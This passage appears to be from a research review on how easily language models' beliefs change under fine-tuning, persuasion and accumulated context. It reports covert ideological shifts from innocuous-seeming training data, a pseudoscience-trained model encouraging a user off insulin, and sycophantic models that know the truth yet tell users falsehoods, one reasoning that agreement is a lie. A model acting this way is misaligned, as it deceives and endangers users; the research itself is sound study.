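Neighbouring positions were harder to teach. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, the fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing models differed by only about one point, and the two right-wing models by nearly two. Neither difference was statistically significant. The training seems to have taught the models which side to take more reliably than how moderates and radicals on that side differ. The models are small and neighbouring positions share many policies, so the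 tests may also have been too coarse to tell the positions apart.

### From tax policy to criminal justice

The answers in these experiments were openly political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether much drier material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The right-leaning answer on the tax base favours taxing consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich. The answers do not mention parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's screening of training data.

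The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about subjects far from economics. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question *p*, the shift is

Δ(*p*) = *s*(*p*, fine-tuned model) − *s*(*p*, original model)

where *s* is the average score over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers averaged the shifts within each category of question and called the range of categories with a significant shift the breadth of the effect.

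They also tested how much of the shift they could get without training, by putting five of the training questions and answers into the original model's prompt and telling it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They define amplification as the shift from fine-tuning minus the shift from this prompt. The table gives both shifts for five of the ten political categories.

| Category | Right: fine-tuned | Right: prompted | Left: fine-tuned | Left: prompted |
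|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment and nature | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Science and technology | −0.21 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Fine-tuning shifted all ten categories in the expected direction, including moral reasoning. Prompting with left-leaning examples had most of the same effect, but right-leaning examples had little effect outside economics. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so the left-leaning examples may only have strengthened that tendency.

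Another test suggests that the original lean is somewhat resistant to change. When the researchers used the economics answers alone, the leftward and rightward shifts were the same size. When they mixed in an equal number of ordinary answers, the average leftward shift fell by half, to 0.10, while the rightward shift almost disappeared, at 0.02. Measuring only how far a model moves would therefore have missed a difference in how easily ordinary answers dilute the shift.

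Judges from three other model families gave very similar results. Training on human-written question-and-answer pages from conservative and progressive think tanks also moved the model in the expected directions, though some of that material was openly political.

But the right-leaning model did not become consistently conservative. It moved from −8.4 to −4.0 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), so it was still well to the left of centre. It also became more extreme in both directions. Its average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out far-left views. A move to the right would not explain the second increase, so training may also have weakened the model's general reluctance to endorse extreme claims.

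Gemma-3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, gave weaker results. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved it 0.09 to the left, and training on right-leaning ones moved it 0.04 to the right. Graham and colleagues describe these shifts as consistent with GPT-4.1's but smaller. However, the balanced answers moved Gemma-3 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning answers did. When the researchers made each version of Gemma-3 choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the versions ranked as expected, with the right-leaning one choosing the left-leaning option least often. The evidence that a narrow slant spreads is therefore good for both models, but the size of the rightward effect in Gemma-3 depends on how it is measured.

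### What an unchanged arithmetic score can show

Graham and colleagues checked whether training had damaged the models by testing them on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The original GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of them, the right-leaning economics model 94.1%, and the left-leaning one 94.5%. Nearly all the other models scored within one percentage point of the original. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) had earlier reported that models fine-tuned towards Republican views still did well on general tests.

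The political answers changed and the rest of the model's knowledge apparently did not, which one could read as support for the strata hypothesis. Arithmetic problems, however, mostly test calculation. They do rely on a few everyday beliefs, so a model that believed eaten apples were still in the bowl would get some of them wrong, but a model could solve nearly all of them while believing that dropped cups stay in the air.

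The study's other checks don't fill this gap. The study labels eight of its categories everyday, but they cover preferences and habits, such as food, holidays and shopping. Training on right-leaning economics moved answers in all eight to the right, by between 0.05 and 0.20. Answers to a control set of 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved. But the judge scored only the political lean of the answers, so it would probably have given a neutral score even to one that contradicted common sense, such as a claim that a finished jigsaw puzzle ceases to exist when someone closes the lid.

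The researchers would have done better to ask about objects and people, for example where a ball is after it rolls behind a sofa, what happens to a plate that slides off a table, or where someone will look for keys that another person has moved. The test items by Ivanova and colleagues would also have worked, and might have revealed a small loss of confidence before the model's answer changed. The researchers would have needed theoretical questions with the same starting probabilities too, such as how gravity weakens with distance.

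Such checks can catch side effects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that training on false claims changed unrelated beliefs in a model with 3 billion parameters but left them largely stable in one with 8 billion. If training on slanted economics changed neither everyday nor theoretical beliefs, that would show only that the training was too narrow to affect either. The strata hypothesis predicts a difference between the two, so testing it requires training strong enough to change at least some of the theoretical answers.

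Graham and colleagues did train one model whose behavior changed well beyond politics. They trained GPT-4.1 on a hundred answers about food safety that contained pseudoscientific claims, such as that food with enough "life force" resists bacteria at room temperature. The model then encouraged a user who had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras". On prompts of this kind, its score for resisting dangerous beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.10. It also solved only 78.4% of the arithmetic problems.

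After only a hundred examples, the model had abandoned established medicine, at least in what it told users. This is the study's most direct evidence that narrow training can overturn answers about theoretical matters, but it is not a comparison with everyday beliefs. The main scale for these models measured whether an answer relied on evidence or on intuition and anecdote, and the judge was told to ignore whether the answer was correct. A reply that cups fall because the earth calls them home would have scored as highly credulous, even though it is right that cups fall.

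### Stated opinions and documents about social issues

A 2026 workshop study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, used both kinds of training. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which the speaker states liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about their worldview. The training also affected their results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

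In the other experiment, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The models' sentiment changed on questions about those subjects but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks stayed the same. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts.

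One explanation is that facts don't settle what someone should do. A model could learn from documents that factory farms cause suffering and still recommend a chicken recipe, because the documents don't cover how to weigh that suffering against a user's request. A conversation in which someone refuses to buy factory-farmed meat makes that judgment explicit.

But the two experiments differed in subject as well as method. One trained models on liberal and conservative views in general, and the other on three specific issues. A broad political outlook might affect a model's answers on a gender-bias task regardless of how the model learned that outlook. The result also contrasts with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose SDF models used false facts when writing code and giving advice. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on a political position through conversations and another copy on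 the same position through documents, then give both the same tasks.

The effect of training can even be limited to answers in the format used for training. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training a model to answer multiple-choice opinion surveys by giving the letter of an answer. Training on almost any one topic brought the model's choices on the other topics closer to those of the survey's respondents, but its free-form answers did not discernibly change. It would be misleading to describe a change only in the model's choice of letters as a change in its views.

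### Does a political view start near even odds?

These experiments suggest that a model's ideology is easy to change, but this may be because the model was never sure of its political opinions. As with weight edits, training could change a view on rent control more easily than a belief about cups simply because the model starts closer to 50% confidence in the view on rent control.

Some political answers moved even though they started far from an even split, which is evidence against this. In the forced-choice test by Graham and colleagues, the original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 96% of the time on criminal justice and 62% of the time on personal relationships. After right-leaning training, these figures fell to 51% and 37%. The drops are about 3.1 and 1.0 in log-odds, so the model moved further on the topic where it had been more one-sided. However, each percentage is an average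 over a dozen or so questions, and the individual questions may differ widely.

The fall to 51% may also overstate how much the model's view changed. The right-leaning model often chose whichever option came first. Across all topics, swapping the options changed its usual choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model. On those questions, it had lost a stable preference for the left-leaning option without gaining one for the right-leaning option.

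In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one to name favourite sports teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than a hundred examples for each. Both versions then rated their support for things like gay marriage and immigration from 0 to 9. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, but after training the probabilities were much more spread out. For instance, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both trained models occasionally rated it at 1.

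Terry had expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but they changed in similar ways and without a clear partisan direction. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant to answer 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, or may just have become less coherent. Training can therefore easily disrupt a model's confident answers without necessarily giving it new beliefs.

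A model can also be highly confident in a rating without being highly confident in an opinion. The original model usually rated the American immigration enforcement agency 5 out of 9, which looks like a firm habit of staying neutral. Llama-2's views on immigration in the study by Chen and colleagues may reflect the same habit, since an undecided model should have moved easily in either direction. Its views started near neutral, and training on a hundred left-leaning answers moved them to about −0.7, but the first hundred right-leaning answers had almost no effect.

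So even odds can't be the whole explanation. But the sceptic still has a point about everyday beliefs, because a model that gives an answer 96% of the time is far less certain than it probably is about falling cups. A fall in log-odds of 3.1 would lower a belief only from 0.999999 to about 0.99998, a difference too small to notice in the model's answers.

### A supply of ready-made opinions

Another objection is that models have already learned to argue for every major political position. Pretraining text contains millions of passages by conservatives, socialists and libertarians, so a small amount of training may only change which of these views the model expresses. There is no comparable body of argument that released cups stay in the air. In economics, Graham and colleagues produced most of the shift with five examples in a prompt, which suggests that the model had already learned the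 opinions.

Someone who thinks ideology really is less entrenched can accept this and argue, following Horton, that ready alternatives are part of what makes a belief easy to change. Prompting also failed to reproduce most of the rightward shift outside economics, so fine-tuning must do more than select an opinion that a few examples in a prompt could have brought out.

This defence preserves the claim that political views are easy to change, but it doesn't support the strata hypothesis, because it sorts beliefs by whether they are contested rather than by whether they are theoretical or everyday. Comparing disputed theories with settled ones could test the two accounts. If a disputed theory about the cause of a mass extinction were as easy to change as a view on rent control, and the inverse-square law were as hard to change as a belief about cups, then disagreement in the training text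 would be a better explanation of how easily beliefs change than the distinction between everyday and theoretical beliefs.

### A new belief or a new character

The most serious objection is that the training may change the character the model plays without changing its beliefs. In some of these experiments, the researchers came close to asking the model to play a character. Paschalides and colleagues began their training prompts by telling the model that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology". Chen and colleagues generated responses with a template that asked for one reflecting "a distinct political ideology".

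Graham and colleagues included no such instructions in their training data, but their models' answers also matched particular characters better than they matched a general shift along a political scale. The right-leaning economics model engaged with claims about race and intelligence when the claims sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on a music professor's praise of classical music moved to the right on personal relationships and to the left on the environment. In a poster on the same work, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt "specific personas" and that the mechanism is still unknown.

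Some of the shift may come from word associations rather than from the models adopting a character. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road and similar questions, the right-leaning economics models chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than the original model did, and the left-leaning models chose them less often. Views on taxation give no reason to prefer a direction, so training on the political meaning of "right" seems to have affected its directional meaning.

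A defender can reply that a character that appears unprompted in every conversation is hard to distinguish from a believer. If the model endorses a view, gives reasons for it and acts on it in unrelated tasks, it meets this report's definition of belief. The effect of political conversations on the gender-bias task is some evidence for this. Terry's models are a much weaker case because they often could not defend their own ratings. Researchers could better distinguish belief from performance by challenging a trained model over several turns, as others have done with SDF models, or by asking it to answer in a different style, because a belief should survive both tests and a performance might not.

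Even if one accepts this reply, the persona account is a problem for the strata hypothesis because it predicts a gap between everyday and other beliefs that doesn't depend on how entrenched they are. A socialist and a conservative disagree about taxes but agree that dropped cups fall. A model that switches from one persona to the other will change its political answers and keep its everyday ones, even if it holds them weakly.

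In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), as Terry describes it, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. Such a character should know nothing of quantum mechanics, but would still expect dropped cups to fall and people to act on what they want. It would also keep some theoretical beliefs, such as the inverse-square law, which Newton published in 1687. Whether a belief changes should depend on whether a person of that time would have held it, rather than on whether it is everyday or theoretical. If the model's everyday answers stayed the same while its theories changed, that would therefore not be evidence that everyday beliefs are harder to change.

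To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a character who rejects an everyday belief. They could write a hundred answers in the voice of someone from a world where spilled milk stays in the air, and another hundred in the voice of someone from a world where gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Neither set should mention anything else unusual. After training one copy of a model on each set, they could use the breadth measure to test whether the milk answers change what the model says about cups, ladders and rain as easily as the gravity answers change what it says about planets and tides. They would also have to test the model in an ordinary setting, such as a user asking where to put a heavy vase. If the model still warned the user about the edge of the shelf, it would have learned to tell a story about floating milk without believing it.

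## Experiments that argue with models or fill their context

Unlike editing or fine-tuning, arguing with a model does not change its weights, so the model returns to its old answers in a new conversation. Persuasion experiments therefore measure whether a model keeps its answer as contrary text accumulates in its context. They need no access to the weights, so researchers can run them on the strongest closed models and raise the same objection against many beliefs.

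### Five beliefs that ought to be firm

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol and colleagues tried to talk models out of five statements: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They began each conversation by asserting the opposite. Once the model had corrected them, they pressed it in four ways, without ever offering evidence against the statement itself. They argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier admissions against it, and criticised how it argued, for instance by saying that it always concedes a little and then becomes evasive.

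A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment about the true one. Admitting some uncertainty while still affirming the true statement did not count.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the earlier models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. GPT-4o then described a flat world where the Sun circles overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models rejected these appeals and explained their flaws. These models gave in only after the researchers got them to concede that they could not check their own reasoning, or attacked their way of arguing.

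These results show that models can give in, but not how often they do. The researchers held five conversations for each model and statement and counted a failure if the model gave in during any of them, so a model that failed once got the same mark as one that failed every time. The number of turns isn't a standard measure of resistance either, because the researchers chose their next move based on the model's replies. They say in one place that they stopped when the model gave in, and in another that they continued for 20 turns regardless. Only the second procedure could show whether a model later returns to the truth.

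None of the five statements belongs to intuitive physics or folk psychology. The Moon landings and the capital of Spain are particular facts that people learn from others. Evolution and the shape of the Earth are theoretical, and the Earth looks flat from the ground. The sum comes closest to an everyday belief. The study also used only one statement from each field, which is too few to compare kinds of belief.

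The experiment would be easy to extend to other beliefs, because its prompts have a blank where the belief goes. The argument that a model only repeats its training text applies as much to the belief that dropped cups fall as to evolution, since a model trained on text has never dropped a cup. If a model gave up its belief in evolution in response to this argument but still believed that cups fall, the argument itself probably wouldn't explain the difference.

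Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated all five statements as contested claims, defending each one while they had a rebuttal and withdrawing it when they had none. They predict that people would more often admit to having no answer and keep the belief anyway, but they did not test this on people. A philosophy student may suspend judgment during a seminar about whether tables exist and still use one.

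### What gives way when two statements conflict

*Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) tests which of two conflicting statements a model gives up. It takes 1,709 general statements from a collection of elementary science facts and pairs each with an observation that conflicts with it. For example, it pairs the statement that sharks live in oceans with someone's report of seeing a shark in a freshwater lake. Following Quine's picture of a web of belief, the paper treats the general statement as central and the circumstances of the observation as peripheral.

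In one task, the model chose whether the observation was better explained by rejecting the general statement or by citing a special circumstance without rejecting it. In another, it saw the general statement and a claim that no special circumstance applied, and chose which to revise. In a third, it wrote its own conclusion. The table gives the percentage of responses that kept the general statement.

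| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 15.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Phi-2 | 90.9 | 62.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.3 | 42.8 | 38.4 |

GPT-4 kept the general statement about four times in five when it had to explain the observation, but about one time in six when it had to revise something. If it had a single order in which it gave up beliefs, the two tasks should have produced similar results. This is some evidence that models have no stable order of this kind.

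However, the wording of the revision task may account for much of the gap. In one pair, the choice was between revising "the moon is the celestial object that is closest to the Earth" and revising a claim that no unusual asteroids or comets were passing by. The observation was that something was closer than the Moon, which directly contradicts the first statement and does not mention the second. A model that picks whichever sentence is contradicted will pick the first, however central it is. Ten people tried the tasks, five on each. Of the five who did the revision task, three protected the general statement more than half the time, and the other two did so more often than the GPT models. People apparently coped with the odd wording better than the models did, but five people are too few to say how much better.

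Kim and Thorne also found that models more readily protected a general statement by supposing an outside cause than by supposing the observer was mistaken. They suggest that models are not used to denying statements in a prompt.

These items are closer to everyday beliefs than the five statements about the Moon, Madrid and so on. A child might notice some of them, such as that cardboard is not magnetic, but would have to be told others, such as that kidneys are in the abdomen. Kim and Thorne did not separate the two kinds. Researchers could sort the items this way, match them for the probability a model gives them, and rerun the tasks on a current model. This comparison would also avoid a problem in the original study, where the protected statement was always general and its rival always specific.

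A small training experiment with GPT-2 supports the same conclusion as the revision task. The model learned direct denials of general statements about as easily as denials of particular encyclopaedic facts. When the training text only described exceptions, such as a shark in a lake, the model still affirmed the general statement after five passes through the text.

### General facts, medicine and academic subjects

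Comparing subjects takes many questions in each. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued with six models about general facts, medical research and social bias, where the model had to judge whether a remark was hateful. All the questions had yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o wrote the misleading messages, which repeated the false answer, argued for it, cited credible sources or appealed to emotion. After each of four turns, the researchers put the question again and kept this check out of the conversation. They defined robustness as

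100 − 100 × (answers that went from right to wrong by turn four) ÷ (all questions)

so a higher score means more resistance.

| Model | General facts | Medicine | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
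| **Average** | **43.5** | **18.0** | **37.7** |

Every model was less robust on medicine than on general facts. Otherwise, the averages hide large differences between models. Mistral was five times as robust on social bias as on general facts, while Llama 3.3 was more robust on general facts. These are small or older models, and their ranking in one subject does not reliably predict their ranking in another.

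Lower initial confidence, rather than subject matter, could explain why the first two columns show models giving way more easily on medical questions than on general ones. To remove uncertain questions, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but GPT-4o was not one of the six models. A question that is easy for GPT-4o may leave a model with 3 billion parameters guessing, and this is most likely with medical research. GPT-4o itself was confident about 86% of the general questions and only 74% of the medical ones. Huang and colleagues also asked models to rate their own confidence, and those that started with lower ratings gave in sooner.

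Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used harder material in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Their framework, DuET-PD, combines multiple-choice questions from thirteen academic and professional fields with safety questions, where one answer is safe and the others are harmful. When a model answered correctly, they argued for a wrong answer over three turns. GPT-4o got 55.85% of the academic questions right at first and 27.32% afterwards, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers. On the safety questions it abandoned only 12%. Across nine models, the average share of correct answers abandoned was 79% for academic questions and 52% for safety questions.

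The academic questions are mostly about theoretical matters, while the safety answers rest largely on value judgments that developers train models to make, and these were harder to change in this experiment. But GPT-4o initially got 85% of the safety questions right, so it was probably surer of those answers, and the comparison has the same weakness as the medical one.

Adding evidence to a wrong answer made surprisingly little difference. Repeating the wrong answer overturned 76% of the seven open models' correct answers, and adding evidence lowered this slightly to 74%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence raised the figure from 32% to 41%. Repetition alone worked about as well as evidence on the open models, so it is doubtful whether they were weighing reasons at all.

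### Moral and political questions

Models also change their answers on matters of value, sometimes without anyone arguing with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to grant. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions after ten rounds of debate, and on 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position on about a quarter of the questions in both cases.

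For political questions, such as whether to support gun control, the researchers had models read long texts by conservative or progressive authors. Grok 4 then changed its position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models looked for material themselves, the changes were smaller, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 therefore shifted four times as often on moral and safety questions as on political ones. This doesn't show that its moral views are weaker, because it debated the moral and safety questions but read about the political ones. The researchers had also chosen moral and safety questions on which models tend to disagree, so many of the starting positions were open to dispute.

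They did check whether the models acted on their new positions, by giving them tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a stance. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. In longer conversations, its stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while its choices kept changing. A single question at the end of a conversation can therefore miss part of the change.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) directly compares facts with opinions, using prompts in which a user mentions that some authority holds a view. In one prompt, the user says that a physics teacher demonstrated that hot water always freezes faster than cold. Llama 3.1 kept a consistent stance in 96.1% of factual cases and 92.1% of opinion cases. The gap is in the direction that the strata hypothesis suggests for ideological beliefs, but it is only four percentage points. Each prompt also contained a passage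 with the relevant evidence, so the model could keep to the right answer by reading the passage.

### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

These numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that moral views are easier to change than general facts, or that medical knowledge is easier to change than both.

| Study | Pressure | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol and colleagues | Up to 20 turns, adapted to the replies | Whether any of five conversations ended in endorsement or suspended judgment |
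| Huang and colleagues | Four prepared turns | Questions on which the model did not go from right to wrong, out of all questions |
| Tan and colleagues | Three prepared turns | Correct answers remaining, out of all questions, or correct answers lost |
| Geng and colleagues | Ten rounds of talk, or up to 80,000 words of reading | Changes from one side to the other, with no side counted as correct |

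The choice of formula alone can make a model look robust or easily swayed. On academic questions, GPT-4o kept correct answers to 27% of the questions and lost 51% of the correct answers it started with. By the formula that Huang and colleagues use, its robustness would be about 71%, because that formula counts questions the model got wrong from the start as ones where it did not give way. Llama 3.1 8B would score 64% by the same formula despite losing nearly all of its correct answers, because it had so few to lose.

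Even when the formula stays the same, small changes in procedure affect the results. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured these effects in eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each model 240 short first-person stories about everyday conduct and asked whether the conduct was wrong or acceptable. They then added one sentence from the user and asked again. As a control, they repeated the question without that sentence and subtracted the changes in judgment that occurred anyway.

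GPT-5-mini shifted by 38 percentage points when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 when a user mildly questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted more under mild questioning, by 22 points compared with 13 for the stated opinion. Across all the wordings of each type, how far a model moved under stated opinions barely predicted how far it would move under questioning. The answer format also mattered, because models under pressure drifted towards the word "no" however the question was phrased.

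They asked each model for its verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. Their most relevant finding is that an opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more in stories where the model's verdicts had varied than in stories where all 21 agreed. This result from current models is good support for the prior-probability explanation. Even unanimous answers could change, though. Claude Sonnet 5 said all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, then called this wrong after one sentence of disagreement. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved on any of the stories, whether or not its verdicts had varied.

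Even if a model gives the same answer 21 times, the probability of the other verdict could still be as high as 13%. Researchers would need the token probabilities to match everyday and theoretical beliefs near the top of the scale.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a task with a definite answer. A short program changes two counters, and the model judges whether one of them passes a threshold. In the cases where the models had wavered, GPT-5-mini moved 61 points more on the moral stories than on the counter task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash moved 65 points more. Of all the persuasion results, this comes closest to comparing two kinds of question at similar starting confidence, and it suggests that starting confidence does not fully explain how far models move.

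The difference may arise because a model can recompute a counter when someone objects, but cannot recompute a verdict. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without writing out any working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers does not distinguish Sonnet's self-correction from Haiku's giving in.

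### Giving in without changing one's mind

Language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to side with the user at the expense of the truth. This could undermine every experiment described so far, because when a model defers to the user, its answer changes but its beliefs may stay the same.

Huang and colleagues told models to maintain correct answers even when faced with persuasive arguments. This instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's average robustness from 60% to 95% and Mistral's from 36% to 72%, although it contained no information about any of the questions. Such a large effect is a sign that the models had been deferring, because deeply held beliefs would not need such a reminder. The instruction may have worked partly by telling the models to repeat their first answer, so the later scores are not a pure measure of belief either.

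In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked at what models wrote in their reasoning as they gave in. They had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns and choose each new tactic based on the tested model's last reply. The user took a false fact for granted in 100 conversations and a stereotype in another 100. The researchers counted a model as having collapsed when it asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed after 5 and after 25 turns.

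| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include between two and eight conversations per model in which the model never stated the truth. Even so, they are far higher than those from short tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which used brief sycophancy probes on four models, reports a rate of zero in 22 of its 24 results. A model can hold its position for a turn or two and still give in when someone keeps pressing.

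In one conversation, the user insisted that stoplights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly answered that they sense metal, kept that answer for eleven turns and then agreed with the user. Its reasoning for that reply described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among the three commercial models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50 to 83% of cases where the model gave in to a false fact, and the correct position in 65 to 87% of cases where it gave in to a stereotype.

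They take this as evidence that models know the truth and choose to please. The evidence is strong where the model calls its reply a lie in its reasoning. It is weaker elsewhere, because the correct fact had already come up many times in the conversation and a model may mention a claim without believing it. But it rules out the simplest reading of the table, that every collapse destroyed a belief.

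All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. The researchers suspect that this comes from training, since developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but have no equivalent way to teach them to defend a fact about stoplights. DuET-PD's safety questions show the same pattern. A model's resistance in conversation may therefore depend on which kinds of agreement developers have penalised. A model might accept a user's false claim about floating cups merely because no one had trained it to resist such claims, which would reveal little about how firmly pretraining had fixed the original belief.

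The effect of emotional appeals also depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues used prepared messages, and emotional appeals were the weakest tactic against most of the older models they tested. In the long adaptive conversations, a model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals and 20% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

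### Supposing something for the sake of argument

A model that says the Earth is flat may only be supposing it, as people do when they discuss a novel or follow an opponent's reasoning. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded replies that openly did. They acknowledge that a model could still have been pretending without saying so. For example, GPT-4o's description of the Sun circling like a lamp could as easily be a story as a conviction.

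*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) suggests that checking whether a model draws the consequences of its new claim is a less reliable test for pretence than it seems. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event would cause another. Many of the events were everyday ones. The models were right at least 90% of the time on questions such as whether heavy rain damages buildings, given that it causes flooding. They did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted what they knew. For example, one question told them that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and they had to work out that it would then help cacti to grow.

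The models only had to suppose the premise about deserts, not believe it, and their answers wavered between it and their ordinary knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples barely helped. So when a model outputs that cups float and then describes a plate smashing on the floor, its old belief may have survived, or it may be bad at combining a strange premise with its other knowledge. Either could explain why the Llama model accepted that a Labrador was a cow but often failed to change the animal's other properties.

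A control could help distinguish a new belief from deference or pretence. Before arguing with a model, researchers could ask it only to suppose that cups float and record which consequences it draws. If it drew no more of them after the argument, the researchers would have no reason to say that the argument had given it a new belief. They could then tell the model that the exercise is over and have a second user, with no stake in the dispute, ask where to put a vase. A model that had only been deferring to the first user or pretending would have no reason to continue. Slocum and colleagues' debates with fine-tuned models had no second user, but those models had learned their false claims from documents before the debate, so deferring to their opponent would have meant giving the claims up.

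Asking models to suppose something false can also show which ordinary beliefs are hardest to set aside. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out their laws and make predictions. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so objects stop when nothing pushes them. Another follows Aristotle's physics. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of these two worlds and none in the third, which has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

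In that third world, the models nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often calculated the amount with formulas from real physics. Science students, by contrast, tend to revert to the expectations they had before being taught. Taken at face value, Zhang's result suggests that textbook relationships interfere with a model's reasoning more than everyday expectations do. However, the models had many more ways to get the amount wrong than the direction, because a quantity can change by any amount but can only rise, fall or stay the same.
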